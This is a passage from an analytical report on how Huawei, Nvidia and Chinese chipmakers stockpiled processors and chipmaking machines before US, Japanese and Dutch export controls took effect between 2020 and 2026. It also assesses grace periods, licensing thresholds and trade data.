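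Huawei probably wrote down parts because its stockpile was unbalanced, with screens and camera modules left over once the processors ran short. Its accounts do not list the parts it wrote down, so this can't be confirmed, but the write-downs peaked in the year it lost TSMC as a supplier.

### How long the stock lasted

The network business had enough chips to keep going. The unnamed sources in the Bloomberg story said Huawei had told Chinese operators that it could support their base-station construction in 2021 and beyond. Its revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7% in 2021, from 302.6 billion yuan to 281.5 billion. Some of the equipment probably got worse. The same sources said that shortages of minor components had forced Huawei to use less advanced Chinese ones, which could raise power consumption. They also said it had promised to pay part of the operators' extra electricity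 costs.

Consumer revenue roughly halved in the same year, from 482.9 billion yuan to 243.4 billion, partly because of the chip shortage and partly because Huawei had sold Honor, its budget phone brand, whose sales no longer counted. Huawei's phones had also lost much of their appeal abroad well before processors became scarce, because they lacked Google's apps. Barrett reported that international shipments in the last quarter of 2020 were already 41% lower than a year earlier.

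Volume explains much of the difference between the phone and base station businesses. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019. At that rate, 8.8 million processors would last less than two weeks, although Huawei planned to use the Kirin 9000 only in its most expensive models. Operators buy far fewer base stations, so 2 million chips could last much longer. Each base station also sells for far more than a phone, which makes it worthwhile to hold its chips for years.

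Counterpoint's Neil Shah expected the phone chips to run out in the first half of 2021. They lasted longer because Huawei rationed them. Huawei sold far fewer phones, and it used 4G chips from the American firm Qualcomm in some models after the US government licensed Qualcomm to supply them. In December 2022 Counterpoint reported that Huawei had exhausted its stock of its own phone processors, more than two years after TSMC's last shipment.

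Small quantities of the stockpiled chips lasted even longer. In December 2023 Huawei began selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5-nanometre processor. Some observers took this as a sign that China could now make such chips itself. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the processor, and that its packaging dated from around the third quarter of 2020. The date suggests that the processor came from the stockpile, and not from the TSMC-made chips that Huawei later obtained through intermediaries.

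Huawei was running out of the chips it most needed, but its total inventory did not show how quickly. At the end of 2021, inventory was only 4% lower than a year earlier, and raw materials had risen slightly. Relative to sales, inventory had even grown, from 107 days to 176, mainly because sales had collapsed. A regulator looking only at these totals might have concluded that Huawei was better supplied than before.

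### Was the grace period a mistake?

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS intended the grace period to avoid harming foreign foundries that had already begun work on Huawei's designs. Those foundries could not have sold Huawei's chips to anyone else. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in production before packaging and testing, so a grace period of about 120 days was close to the time needed to finish work begun just before the rule.

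There was little reason to protect foundries beyond letting them finish existing work. TSMC said in July 2020 that losing Huawei was unlikely to affect its revenue, because other customers wanted the capacity. It forecast year-on-year growth of 20% for the July–September quarter. BIS was therefore right to stop new production immediately and let only existing work continue. Delaying the whole rule by 120 days would have let Huawei keep ordering all summer.

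It is harder to establish how many chips Huawei received under the clause. The clearest case is the Kirin 9000, which TSMC made with its 5-nanometre process. Volume production with that process began only in the first half of 2020, so most of the 8.8 million processors probably left Taiwan during the grace period. Many of the 2 million base-station chips must have arrived earlier, because TSMC had been increasing their production since late 2019. No public source shows how many of them were shipped before 15 May and how many after.

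The year before the May 2020 rule was probably more useful to Huawei than the 120 days after it. By then Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year, and the press had been reporting since February that Washington might restrict its supplies from TSMC. Most of the growth in Huawei's inventories had already happened by the end of 2019. With a shorter grace period, Huawei would have made fewer phones, but it would still have had the chips that TSMC had already delivered.

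BIS could still have treated base-station chips differently from phone processors. American officials worried most about Huawei's role in 5G networks, yet the clause gave both kinds of chip 120 days. Excluding base-station chips from the grace period would have forced TSMC to scrap some unfinished work, but the US government could have offered to pay for it. The restrictions hurt Huawei's phone business most, while its stockpile kept the 5G business supplied.

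## Nvidia's A800 and H800, and the rule brought forward, 2022 to 2023

In 2020 BIS gave Huawei's suppliers 120 days to finish their work, but two years later it gave Nvidia, the main supplier of AI processors, no grace period for Chinese orders. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that any future export of its A100 processor to China or Russia needed a licence, "effective immediately", according to a stock-exchange filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. The requirement also covered the H100, a much faster successor that Nvidia was about to launch, and any server containing either chip.

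### A letter to one company

BIS imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter. The agency can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in China, Russia or a few other countries, but it rarely did so at the time, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). Nvidia, a listed company, disclosed the letter on 31 August because about $400 million of its expected sales in China that quarter were at risk.

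The letter also threatened Nvidia's own operations, because it did some development and distribution work in China and Hong Kong. The government quickly made exceptions, which Nvidia listed in a second filing, reproduced in PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*. Nvidia could make the transfers it needed to keep developing the H100, support American users of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and process A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. Chinese customers still needed licences, a spokesperson told reporters (The National, 2022), so Nvidia could ship A100s from Hong Kong but couldn't sell them to companies there without permission.

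Such a letter binds only its recipient, so other companies that already owned the chips could still sell them. At a BIS briefing in October, someone pointed out that Nvidia and AMD had received letters but the manufacturers who build their chips into servers had not. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, would not discuss the letters but confirmed that 21 October was the last day to ship such servers to China without a licence. A server maker with A100s in stock therefore apparently had eight weeks after Nvidia's letter to sell them to Chinese customers. No public figures show how many companies did so.

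### The two-part test of October 2022

The public rule followed on 7 October. Its limits on chipmaking machines applied that day, but its chip controls took effect two weeks later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From then on, a company in China that held A100s also needed a licence to sell them to another company in China. The delay mattered less because the letters had already stopped the two main American sellers.

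A chip needed a licence only if it passed both of these limits:

- its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS later called this measure, came to 4,800 or more; and
- it could exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Kendler described the first limit as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 300 × 16 = 4,800. The second limit made some sense because companies train large AI models on thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results. BIS also wanted a narrow rule that would disturb as little ordinary trade as possible. But because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a seller could escape it by changing whichever one was cheaper to change.

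Nvidia changed the data speed. The table applies the test to the server versions of four chips, using Nvidia's published specifications. The speeds are for NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between processors.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | Multiplied by 16 | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence for China under the 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
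| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

The A800 had the same computing power as the A100, but its links were a third slower. The H800 was exempt even though it had more than three times the computing power named in the rule. Both chips also connect to the rest of the server through a standard port. With that port included, the total transfer rate is about 464 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 528 for the H800, both below the rule's threshold of 600.

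The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so Nvidia could not comply by slowing the links with software that a customer might later remove. Nvidia said publicly that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

How much the slower links hurt a buyer depended on the work. Suppose a processor spends 90 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 10 milliseconds waiting for data from its neighbours. With links at two-thirds of the original speed, the A800 would wait 15 milliseconds, making the whole step 5% longer than on an A100. The H800 would wait 22.5 milliseconds, making its step 12.5% longer than on an H100. The penalty grows when chips have to exchange more data, but engineers can reduce it by having the chips calculate while data is moving. (Nvidia also cut the H800's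 speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training AI.)

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how useful these chips could be when it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to hide much of the delay from the slower links.

### What Chinese buyers ordered

In the quarter that ended in October 2022, sales of alternative products in China largely made up for the A100 sales Nvidia lost because of the letter, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia Q3 FY23 results*. Nvidia confirmed in November that it was offering the A800. Customers still had to test the new chip before installing it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Revenue Drops Further, But Demand for Ada GPUs Exceeds Supply* noted, so large deployments would have come later. The H800 became public only in March 2023. Chinese buyers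 therefore had lawful access to the A800 for almost a year and to the H800 for about seven months.

Buyers had several reasons to hurry. In June 2023 the press reported that Washington was considering a rule covering the A800. BIS was also consulting its technical advisory committees about new limits. In July it imposed a further licence requirement on some A100 and H100 products bound for certain customers and regions, including parts of the Middle East, according to Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report*.

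Two press reports from that year mention about $5 billion in Chinese orders, but they describe different things. In August the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The buyers reportedly feared new US restrictions.

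The Wall Street Journal published the second report at the end of October, after the new rule. It covered only deliveries planned for 2024, worth more than $5 billion, which Nvidia might now have to cancel. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) lists Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance among the customers. Adding the two reports' figures would probably count most of the 2024 orders twice. If both reports were accurate and covered the same customers, orders for 2024 grew by at least a quarter in under three months.

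Most of the chips in both figures were not due to arrive until 2024, so neither figure measures a stockpile. Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 by the time of the second report, so the A800s in the August report had probably arrived. It isn't clear how much of the buying was driven by expected export controls. The success of ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush for AI processors, and a company that wanted chips in 2024 had to order early even if it expected no new controls.

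BIS could have closed the gap sooner by sending Nvidia a letter about the A800 in November 2022. The letter would have needed no new formula and could have taken effect immediately. It would have punished Nvidia for complying with a test that BIS had only just published, while leaving competitors free to make similar chips. But it could have served as a stopgap while BIS wrote a general rule, as an earlier letter had in August. Because BIS waited, Nvidia could sell the chips for a year while Chinese companies were building their first large language models.

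### The new limits of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the data speed test with a rule based on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip faced restrictions if it met any one row of this table. The limits come from Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for data-centre chips bound for China |
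|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may require a licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which may require a licence |

The first row alone covered the A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at 15,824. It also covered the L40S, which Nvidia had not designed for China. The old rule had exempted that chip despite its computing power because it has no NVLink connection.

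BIS added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut the A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, and a buyer could connect two of them to recover most of the original performance. But halving the chip also halves its area, from 826 square millimetres to 413, so the density stays at about 6.0 and the second row applies. To avoid even the notice requirement, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, nearly twice as much as an A100, making it costly to produce.

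The rule also limited purchases through other countries. As Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement, the rule extended the licence requirement to destinations such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or had an ultimate parent there. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the requirement by buying chips through an overseas subsidiary.

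In early 2024 Nvidia reported that it had received no approvals under the notice procedure for exports to customers in China. It had also received no licences to ship the restricted chips there.

### Six days instead of thirty-one

BIS had set 17 November as the effective date, 31 days after it released the rule. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was pushing to deliver before the deadline some of the chips its Chinese customers had ordered for 2024.

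On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). This stopped unlicensed shipments of the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. For Chinese buyers, the main change was the loss of the A800, H800 and L40S, because the A100 and H100 had needed licences since 2022. The notice cut the time between the announcement and the cut-off from 31 days to six. Buyers still had almost four months after the June press reports to buy the A800 and H800.

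Nvidia had said that the rule would also cover the L40, a less powerful data-centre chip, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, but the earlier date in the notice applied to neither. The L40's TPP was below 4,800, and the RTX 4090 was not a data-centre product. Other companies could apparently also keep to the published date of 17 November unless they had received notices of their own. The rule still gave that date when it appeared in the Federal Register on 25 October, two days after Nvidia's notice.

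The government did not publicly explain the change. Nvidia gave no reason in its filing, and the Commerce Department declined to comment, according to a Reuters report reposted on SemiWiki (2023). The most likely explanation is the attempt to bring forward the 2024 deliveries. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set earlier dates only for provisions that it thought warranted them, and it had already acknowledged that delays give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

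A rough calculation suggests that the earlier date stopped Nvidia from shipping about $1 billion of chips to China and the other affected regions. These regions had been providing about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune (2023). That revenue was $14.5 billion in the 13 weeks to 29 October, so sales to these regions came to about $3.6 billion, or $40 million a day. The estimate assumes that sales would have continued at that pace for the 25 days that the notice removed. The figure for China alone would be lower, but a rush could have raised the total if Nvidia had sent China chips that it had planned to deliver elsewhere.

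Even $1 billion is only a fifth of the orders reportedly at risk. Nvidia could not have delivered most of the chips ordered for 2024 by 17 November, because it was struggling to meet demand around the world. Chinese buyers therefore lost many more chips to the rule itself than to its early start. Removing the 25 days was still worthwhile, because $1 billion would have bought about 100,000 A800s at the price implied by the August report.

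Nvidia told investors that the earlier date would have no meaningful near-term effect on its results because it had other customers waiting. Its data-centre sales to China "declined significantly" in the quarter after the rule, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, but its total data-centre sales kept growing.

Bringing the date forward may have made later rushes harder to prevent. Chinese buyers had learned that a published grace period could disappear within a week, which gave them a reason to order before the next announcement. Nvidia soon offered them another chip, the H20, designed to fit under the 2023 limits. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence until Nvidia received another government notice in April 2025.

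## Chipmaking machines bought before the Japanese and Dutch controls, 2022 to 2024

While Nvidia was slowing its processors to keep selling them in China, Chinese chipmakers were buying the machines they needed to make more chips at home. The US rule of October 2022 covered those machines too, but Japanese and Dutch companies make many of the best ones, and their governments didn't bring in their own controls until the summer of 2023. Some Dutch machines could still ship until the end of that year.

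### Why machines are worth storing

Unlike a stockpile of chips, which shrinks as its owner uses it, a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips for years. Suppose a set of machines processes 1,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) a month, and each wafer yields 30 good processors. Over five years, the set makes 1.8 million processors. A control that takes effect the day after delivery doesn't reduce that output, provided the owner can keep the machines running.

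Machines also lose their value slowly. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (printing circuit patterns onto wafers with light), still resells old ones. Eight of the 121 systems it sold in the third quarter of 2026 were refurbished, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If holding a machine costs 12% of its price a year, the rule for early buying justifies about 50 months of supply in the central case, compared with 17 months at the 35% assumed earlier for chips.

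Storing machines has drawbacks too. A production line needs equipment to print patterns, deposit thin films, etch them away, clean the wafer and inspect the result, and one missing type can idle all the others. A stored machine also produces nothing until it is installed, which usually takes the manufacturer's engineers.

Many machines can make several generations of chips, so the buyer does not have to guess exactly which chips it will want to make. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington judged in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Chinese firms were probably trying to use such equipment in advanced production. A machine that a factory buys lawfully for older chips can therefore weaken a control on newer ones.

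### Almost fifteen months to buy

ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch government has kept those out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In 2023 the dispute was over the next best kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print finer lines by using a film of water between the lens and the wafer. A factory can make fairly advanced chips with them by printing a single layer in several passes.

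Countries usually agree on such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export rules for goods with military uses. It works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands and reached an understanding with them in early 2023. Taking part was a change for Japan, which until then had put into domestic law only the restrictions found on multilateral lists, according to *Japan’s Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in a trade law journal.

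| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States | Restricts machines for advanced chip factories in China |
| 8 March 2023 | Netherlands | Announces that controls are coming |
| 31 March 2023 | Japan | Announces controls on 23 kinds of equipment |
| 30 June 2023 | Netherlands | Publishes its rules |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | Controls take effect |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Controls take effect, but ASML has licences to keep shipping |
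| 17 October 2023 | United States | Adds some older immersion machines, for a limited number of factories |
| 31 December 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's licences for China run out |

Japan's list included eleven kinds of deposition equipment, four of lithography equipment and three of etching equipment. It did not single out China. Exporters needed individual licences to ship to about 160 countries, and the government could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. Buyers had 114 days between the announcement and the start of the controls.

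The Dutch gave more notice, announcing their plans in March before they had drafted the law. ASML warned in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that this would take time. The final rules covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, according to the company's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). Other immersion machines remained free of Dutch controls.

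On 1 September 2023, the day the Dutch rules took effect, ASML said it had the licences it needed to fulfil signed contracts and ship the controlled machines until the end of the year. TMTPost's *ASML* (2023) reported that the company expected to get essentially no licences for Chinese customers from 1 January 2024. The 2023 licences were more useful to buyers than a US savings clause, because ASML could finish building a machine after the rules took effect and still ship it by the end of the year.

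The Dutch government cut this period short for a few buyers. On 1 January, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had recently revoked part of a licence for two of the newest immersion models, affecting "a small number of customers in China". The United States had reportedly pressed for this, according to Li's *ASML Confirms Dutch Partially Revokes China Export Licenses as US Reportedly Presses* (2024). As with Nvidia ten weeks earlier, the restriction took effect before the published date.

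Chinese chipmakers had almost fifteen months between the first US rule and the last licensed Dutch shipments. Washington could have tried to claim authority over foreign machines immediately through its foreign direct product rule. It negotiated instead and got controls that allied governments would enforce themselves, but the negotiations gave buyers time to buy machines.

### What China imported

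Chinese customs data show that imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.4 billion in October 2022 to $4.3 billion in October 2023. This comparison slightly overstates the underlying increase, because the new US rule had led some exporters to pause shipments in October 2022. But imports for all of 2023 came to almost $40 billion, and in the first seven months of 2024 they reached $25.9 billion, up 44% on the same months of 2023.

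If these totals cover the same products, imports surged in the last five months of 2023. The $25.9 billion imported in the first seven months of 2024 was a 44% increase, so imports in the same months of 2023 were about $18 billion, or $2.6 billion a month. That leaves about $22 billion for the rest of 2023, or $4.4 billion a month. The average for the first seven months of 2024 was $3.7 billion a month.

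China's imports of chipmaking machines jumped after Japan's controls took effect and while the Dutch licences were running out, then fell by about a sixth, to $3.7 billion a month. At that lower rate, China would have spent roughly $3.5 billion less over the five months in late 2023, which is a crude estimate of how much the Dutch deadline added. Imports stayed well above their old level after the deadline passed. This was the larger change, and a rush to beat one date can't explain it.

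### Japan's exports rose after the controls began

Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, tested whether Japan's rule changed its trade with China. They used monthly export data from January 2021 to December 2023 to compare chipmaking machines with 27 similar kinds of machinery that the rule did not cover. They also compared sales to China with sales to the countries that Japanese firms could still supply under a general licence. Together, these comparisons remove changes that affected all Japanese machinery, all Chinese purchases or all buyers of chipmaking machines.

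Their coefficients are logarithms, so a value of 0.191 means exports were e^0.191 = 1.21 times what the comparison would predict, or 21% higher. The table gives their results for chipmaking machines sold to China, with percentages calculated the same way.

| Period | Main estimate | Adjusted for seasons | Adjusted for earlier trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced but not in force (April to July 2023) | 0.191 (21%) | 0.196 (22%) | 0.240 (27%) |
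| In force (August to December 2023) | 0.562 (75%) | 0.529 (70%) | 0.579 (78%) |

The rise after the announcement is consistent with buying ahead of the controls, although the first two estimates for that period are only weakly significant. The second row is harder to explain, because exports should have fallen from August if buyers had rushed to beat the July deadline and the controls had then stopped sales.

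Japan's export statistics can obscure the effect of its controls because they put all chipmaking machines under a single code, including many that the controls did not cover. Hayakawa and colleagues therefore used Chinese import records, which split the machines into ten types. After the controls began, imports from Japan of one type of lithography machine rose to about five times the expected level. The researchers suggest that these were older models outside the controls, which Chinese factories may have used to make power chips for electric cars. Over the same months, imports of equipment for physical vapour deposition, a way of coating wafers with thin films, fell by about 65%. Even these ten types mix controlled and uncontrolled machines.

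The mismatch between trade codes and export controls is clearest for inspection equipment. Japan controlled only one kind, which checks the patterned masks used in EUV lithography. China had little use for it because it had no EUV machines. Yet Japanese exports to China under the broader inspection code roughly doubled after the controls took effect, so nearly all of the increase must have been in unrestricted equipment.

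Delivery times may explain some of the rest. A machine ordered in May might not ship until the autumn, and by then the exporter may have a licence for it. The data end five months after the controls began, so they can't show whether sales fell once the manufacturers had filled such orders. The study is good evidence that Japan's controls did not cause a broad fall in trade in 2023, but it provides much less information about how many of the controlled machines China bought early.

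### What happened to other countries' sales

A second study covers more countries and a longer period. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It tracks 32 product codes through four rounds of US controls. For each exporter, it compares controlled products sold to China with the same products sold elsewhere and with uncontrolled semiconductor products sold to China.

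US exports of chips to China fell by about 21%, though this is significant only at the 10% level. US exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.5 billion a year, compared with the average before the controls. The EU's exports rose by 139%, Singapore's by 94% and Japan's by 65%, while Taiwan's fell by 38%.

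Bonnet and colleagues interpret the increase mainly as Chinese firms switching from US suppliers to unrestricted ones, spurred by fear that Japan and the Netherlands would soon impose their own controls. Switching probably explains some of it. American suppliers lost market share in China, and a factory that can't buy an American etching machine will look for a Japanese one. But if switching were the main cause, US equipment exports should have fallen by a similar amount. The study found no significant fall, so China was buying more equipment overall.

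American companies may also account for some of the "foreign" increase. CSIS compared the Chinese sales of the three largest US toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, with exports of such equipment from the United States. The ratio of sales to exports rose from 1.1 in 2016 to 3.1 in 2024 because the firms increasingly shipped from factories abroad, including in Singapore and Malaysia. A Chinese buyer's imports could therefore shift from the United States to Singapore in the trade data even if the supplier stayed the same.

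An earlier study, Hayakawa's *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024), seems to contradict this one. It found that US rules had reduced equipment exports to China from the United States and the Netherlands but had not changed Japan's. Its data stop in September 2023, before most of the surge. The October 2022 rule also appeared to lower the price of Dutch exports but not their quantity, which would fit a shift towards cheaper machines. For US exports, the study compares American sellers with other suppliers of the same goods to China in the same month, so flat American sales in a booming market count as a fall. The two studies' results for the United States may therefore both be right.

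The timing in the newer study fits early buying fairly well. Other countries' exports rose only slightly at first and grew much faster after about eight months. Eight months after the US controls of October 2022 was June 2023, when Japan had published its rules and the Dutch were about to publish theirs. However, the US controls of late 2023 had a larger estimated effect than those of 2022 (74% against 28%), and most of the months after them came after the Japanese and Dutch deadlines. Buyers' continued fear of new controls could explain this, but so could the construction of more factories.

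### ASML's backlog and China's new factories

China accounted for 8% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2023, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. By the third quarter its share was 46%. Taipei Times (2023) reported that Chinese chipmakers had increased their orders ahead of the expected controls.

ASML gave a different explanation. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told investors in October 2023 that Chinese customers had placed most of that year's orders in 2022. Demand had far exceeded supply, and ASML had filled "significantly less than 50%" of Chinese orders over the previous two years. When customers elsewhere delayed their purchases in 2023, ASML could ship those orders. The remarks appear in Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023).

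ASML's accounts support him. China's 46% share of that quarter's €5.3 billion in system sales was about €2.4 billion. New orders from all countries for everything except EUV machines, which China could not buy, came to only €2.1 billion. Unless other customers cancelled a lot of orders, China received more from ASML that quarter than it ordered, and its backlog of orders shrank.

This rules out a sudden burst of new orders as the cause of the third-quarter jump, but it doesn't rule out stockpiling. Chinese firms had good reasons to worry about export controls before 2023, because ASML had been unable to ship EUV machines to China since 2019 and the United States had put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List in December 2020. A customer that expects to receive less than half of what it orders also has a reason to order more than it needs. Some of the 2022 orders were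 probably inflated for one or both of these reasons, and China then received the machines when demand elsewhere weakened.

State-backed factory building is the most serious rival explanation. In 2015, three years before the US ban on supplying ZTE, the Chinese government published targets for replacing foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. Its main semiconductor investment fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019, according to Bonnet and colleagues. They also found that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. Factories take a long time to equip, so much of that output must have come from machines that were bought before 2023 and were in use rather than in storage.

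The 66.2% estimate depends on how the researchers account for this kind of demand. In a stricter version, they removed monthly changes in China's demand for each wider family of products, and the coefficient fell from 0.508 to 0.313, which corresponds to an increase of about 37%.

Executives at companies that sell chipmaking machines have described stockpiling by Chinese customers. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" earlier purchases. The following month, a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers over several years. CSIS, which collected these remarks, concluded that many machines in China were probably still waiting to be installed. It also noted that leading US, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had all grown faster in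 China than elsewhere.

The two explanations are compatible. A company that plans to open a factory in 2026 and buys the machines in 2023 is both expanding and stockpiling. Chinese firms probably bought most of this equipment for factories they intended to build anyway. Fear of controls probably led them to buy it sooner, though customs data can't show how much sooner.

### Parts and repairs

Governments can still make a chipmaking machine less useful after it is delivered by restricting the replacement parts, software and skilled maintenance it needs. In the third quarter of 2023, €1.4 billion of ASML's €6.7 billion in sales came from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already owned.

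If a machine ran 90% of the time with the manufacturer's support and 70% without it, a factory would need nine unsupported machines to do the work of seven supported ones. The loss can be much worse if the factory has only one machine of that type, since every wafer has to wait when it breaks down.

The US rules of October 2022 restricted support as well as sales. Exporters needed a licence for goods, including parts, that they knew were going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. These chips were defined as processors with features of 16 nanometres or less, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or less. Under a separate requirement, Americans needed a licence for their own work supporting such factories, even if they worked for foreign companies.

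Before then, toolmakers could help Chinese customers plan an advanced factory, install its machines and fix them when they broke. Industry sources told CSIS that this help sometimes included paid research on advanced production methods. When toolmakers withdrew their engineers, the factories therefore lost both repairs and expertise, and buyers can't stockpile expertise as they can machines.

Chinese customers also bought spare parts early, as these are easier to store than machines. Industry sources said that Chinese buyers had begun requiring US and foreign toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and to keep US citizens out of the supply chain. A few Chinese companies had started reducing their reliance on the United States much earlier. In 2019, when no major US control applied to it, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to replace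 American technology.

The main weakness of the servicing restrictions was that they depended on what the factory made. As of November 2024, toolmakers could still legally support Chinese factories producing older chips. If a factory used the same type of machine for both older and newer chips, the supplier had to know which machines made which chips, and the customer had a strong incentive not to say. A ban on all servicing would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have disrupted production of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the US government had chosen not to restrict.

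Buyers with more notice can take delivery of more machines, but they will then need more parts and maintenance later, which gives servicing restrictions one clear advantage over deadlines. A government that expects a long buying window, as the United States should have in 2022, therefore has more reason to restrict servicing from the start.

### Buying after the deadline, up to 2026

Wennink did not expect a repeat of 2023. He told investors that ASML had been filling backlogged orders and that the new US rule would block immersion machine shipments to "a handful" of Chinese factories. But a year later, China's share of sales was slightly higher. The figures for 2024 to 2026 come from ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025), The Edge Singapore and Tom's Hardware.

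| Quarter | China's share of ASML's system sales |
|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | 8% |
| April to June 2023 | 24% |
| July to September 2023 | 46% |
| July to September 2024 | 47% |
| April to June 2025 | 27% |
| July to September 2025 | 42% |
| July to September 2026 | 23% |

Chinese factories could keep buying because the controls left out many machines. Most factories could buy ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, since the US rule restricted sales of these models only to certain advanced sites. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for both models from the United States, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). ASML described the change as a way to harmonise licensing. A single government now decided on exports of all ASML's newer immersion machines.

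Further controls remained possible. In October 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives called for tighter limits on sales by ASML and other toolmakers. ASML expected Chinese demand to fall "significantly" in 2026 from its very strong level in the previous two years (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025).

China's share of ASML's system sales fell, but its purchases fell much less, because ASML was selling far more to customers elsewhere. In the third quarter of 2026, China accounted for 23% of about €8.4 billion in system sales, or roughly €1.9 billion. That is only a fifth less than the €2.4 billion in the same quarter of 2023, at the height of the rush. If Chinese firms had mostly been buying machines they did not need for years, sales to China should have fallen further by now.

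ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed this to "intrinsic demand", meaning new Chinese factories and orders for mainstream processors and memory. He expected China to provide about 20% of system revenue in 2026 and demand to be strong in 2027 and beyond, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). ASML benefits if investors believe him, but three years of sales are hard to explain by stockpiling alone.

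Stockpiling has also become harder to identify from orders. Because of the AI boom, ASML expects more demand than it can meet in 2027 and 2028, and some customers already want to reserve machines for 2030. Most of ASML's sales now go to Taiwan and South Korea, whose chipmakers don't face these controls and are ordering years ahead to secure a place in the queue. Chinese firms have the same reason to order early, besides any fear of new restrictions.

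## Memory chips and Huawei's processor dies, 2024 to early 2025

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI processors, but in 2024 SMIC was struggling to make the processor dies for them, and no Chinese company could supply the memory in large quantities. Huawei stockpiled both from abroad. The memory came mostly from Samsung, before a US control on it took effect. The dies came from TSMC, even though US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

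### What an AI accelerator is made of

An AI accelerator, or AI processor, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it consists of stacks of memory dies. Both sit on a base called an interposer, which connects them with thousands of tiny wires. Ordinary memory connects through a circuit board and delivers data far more slowly, according to a 2026 study of Huawei's chips by the research group Epoch AI.

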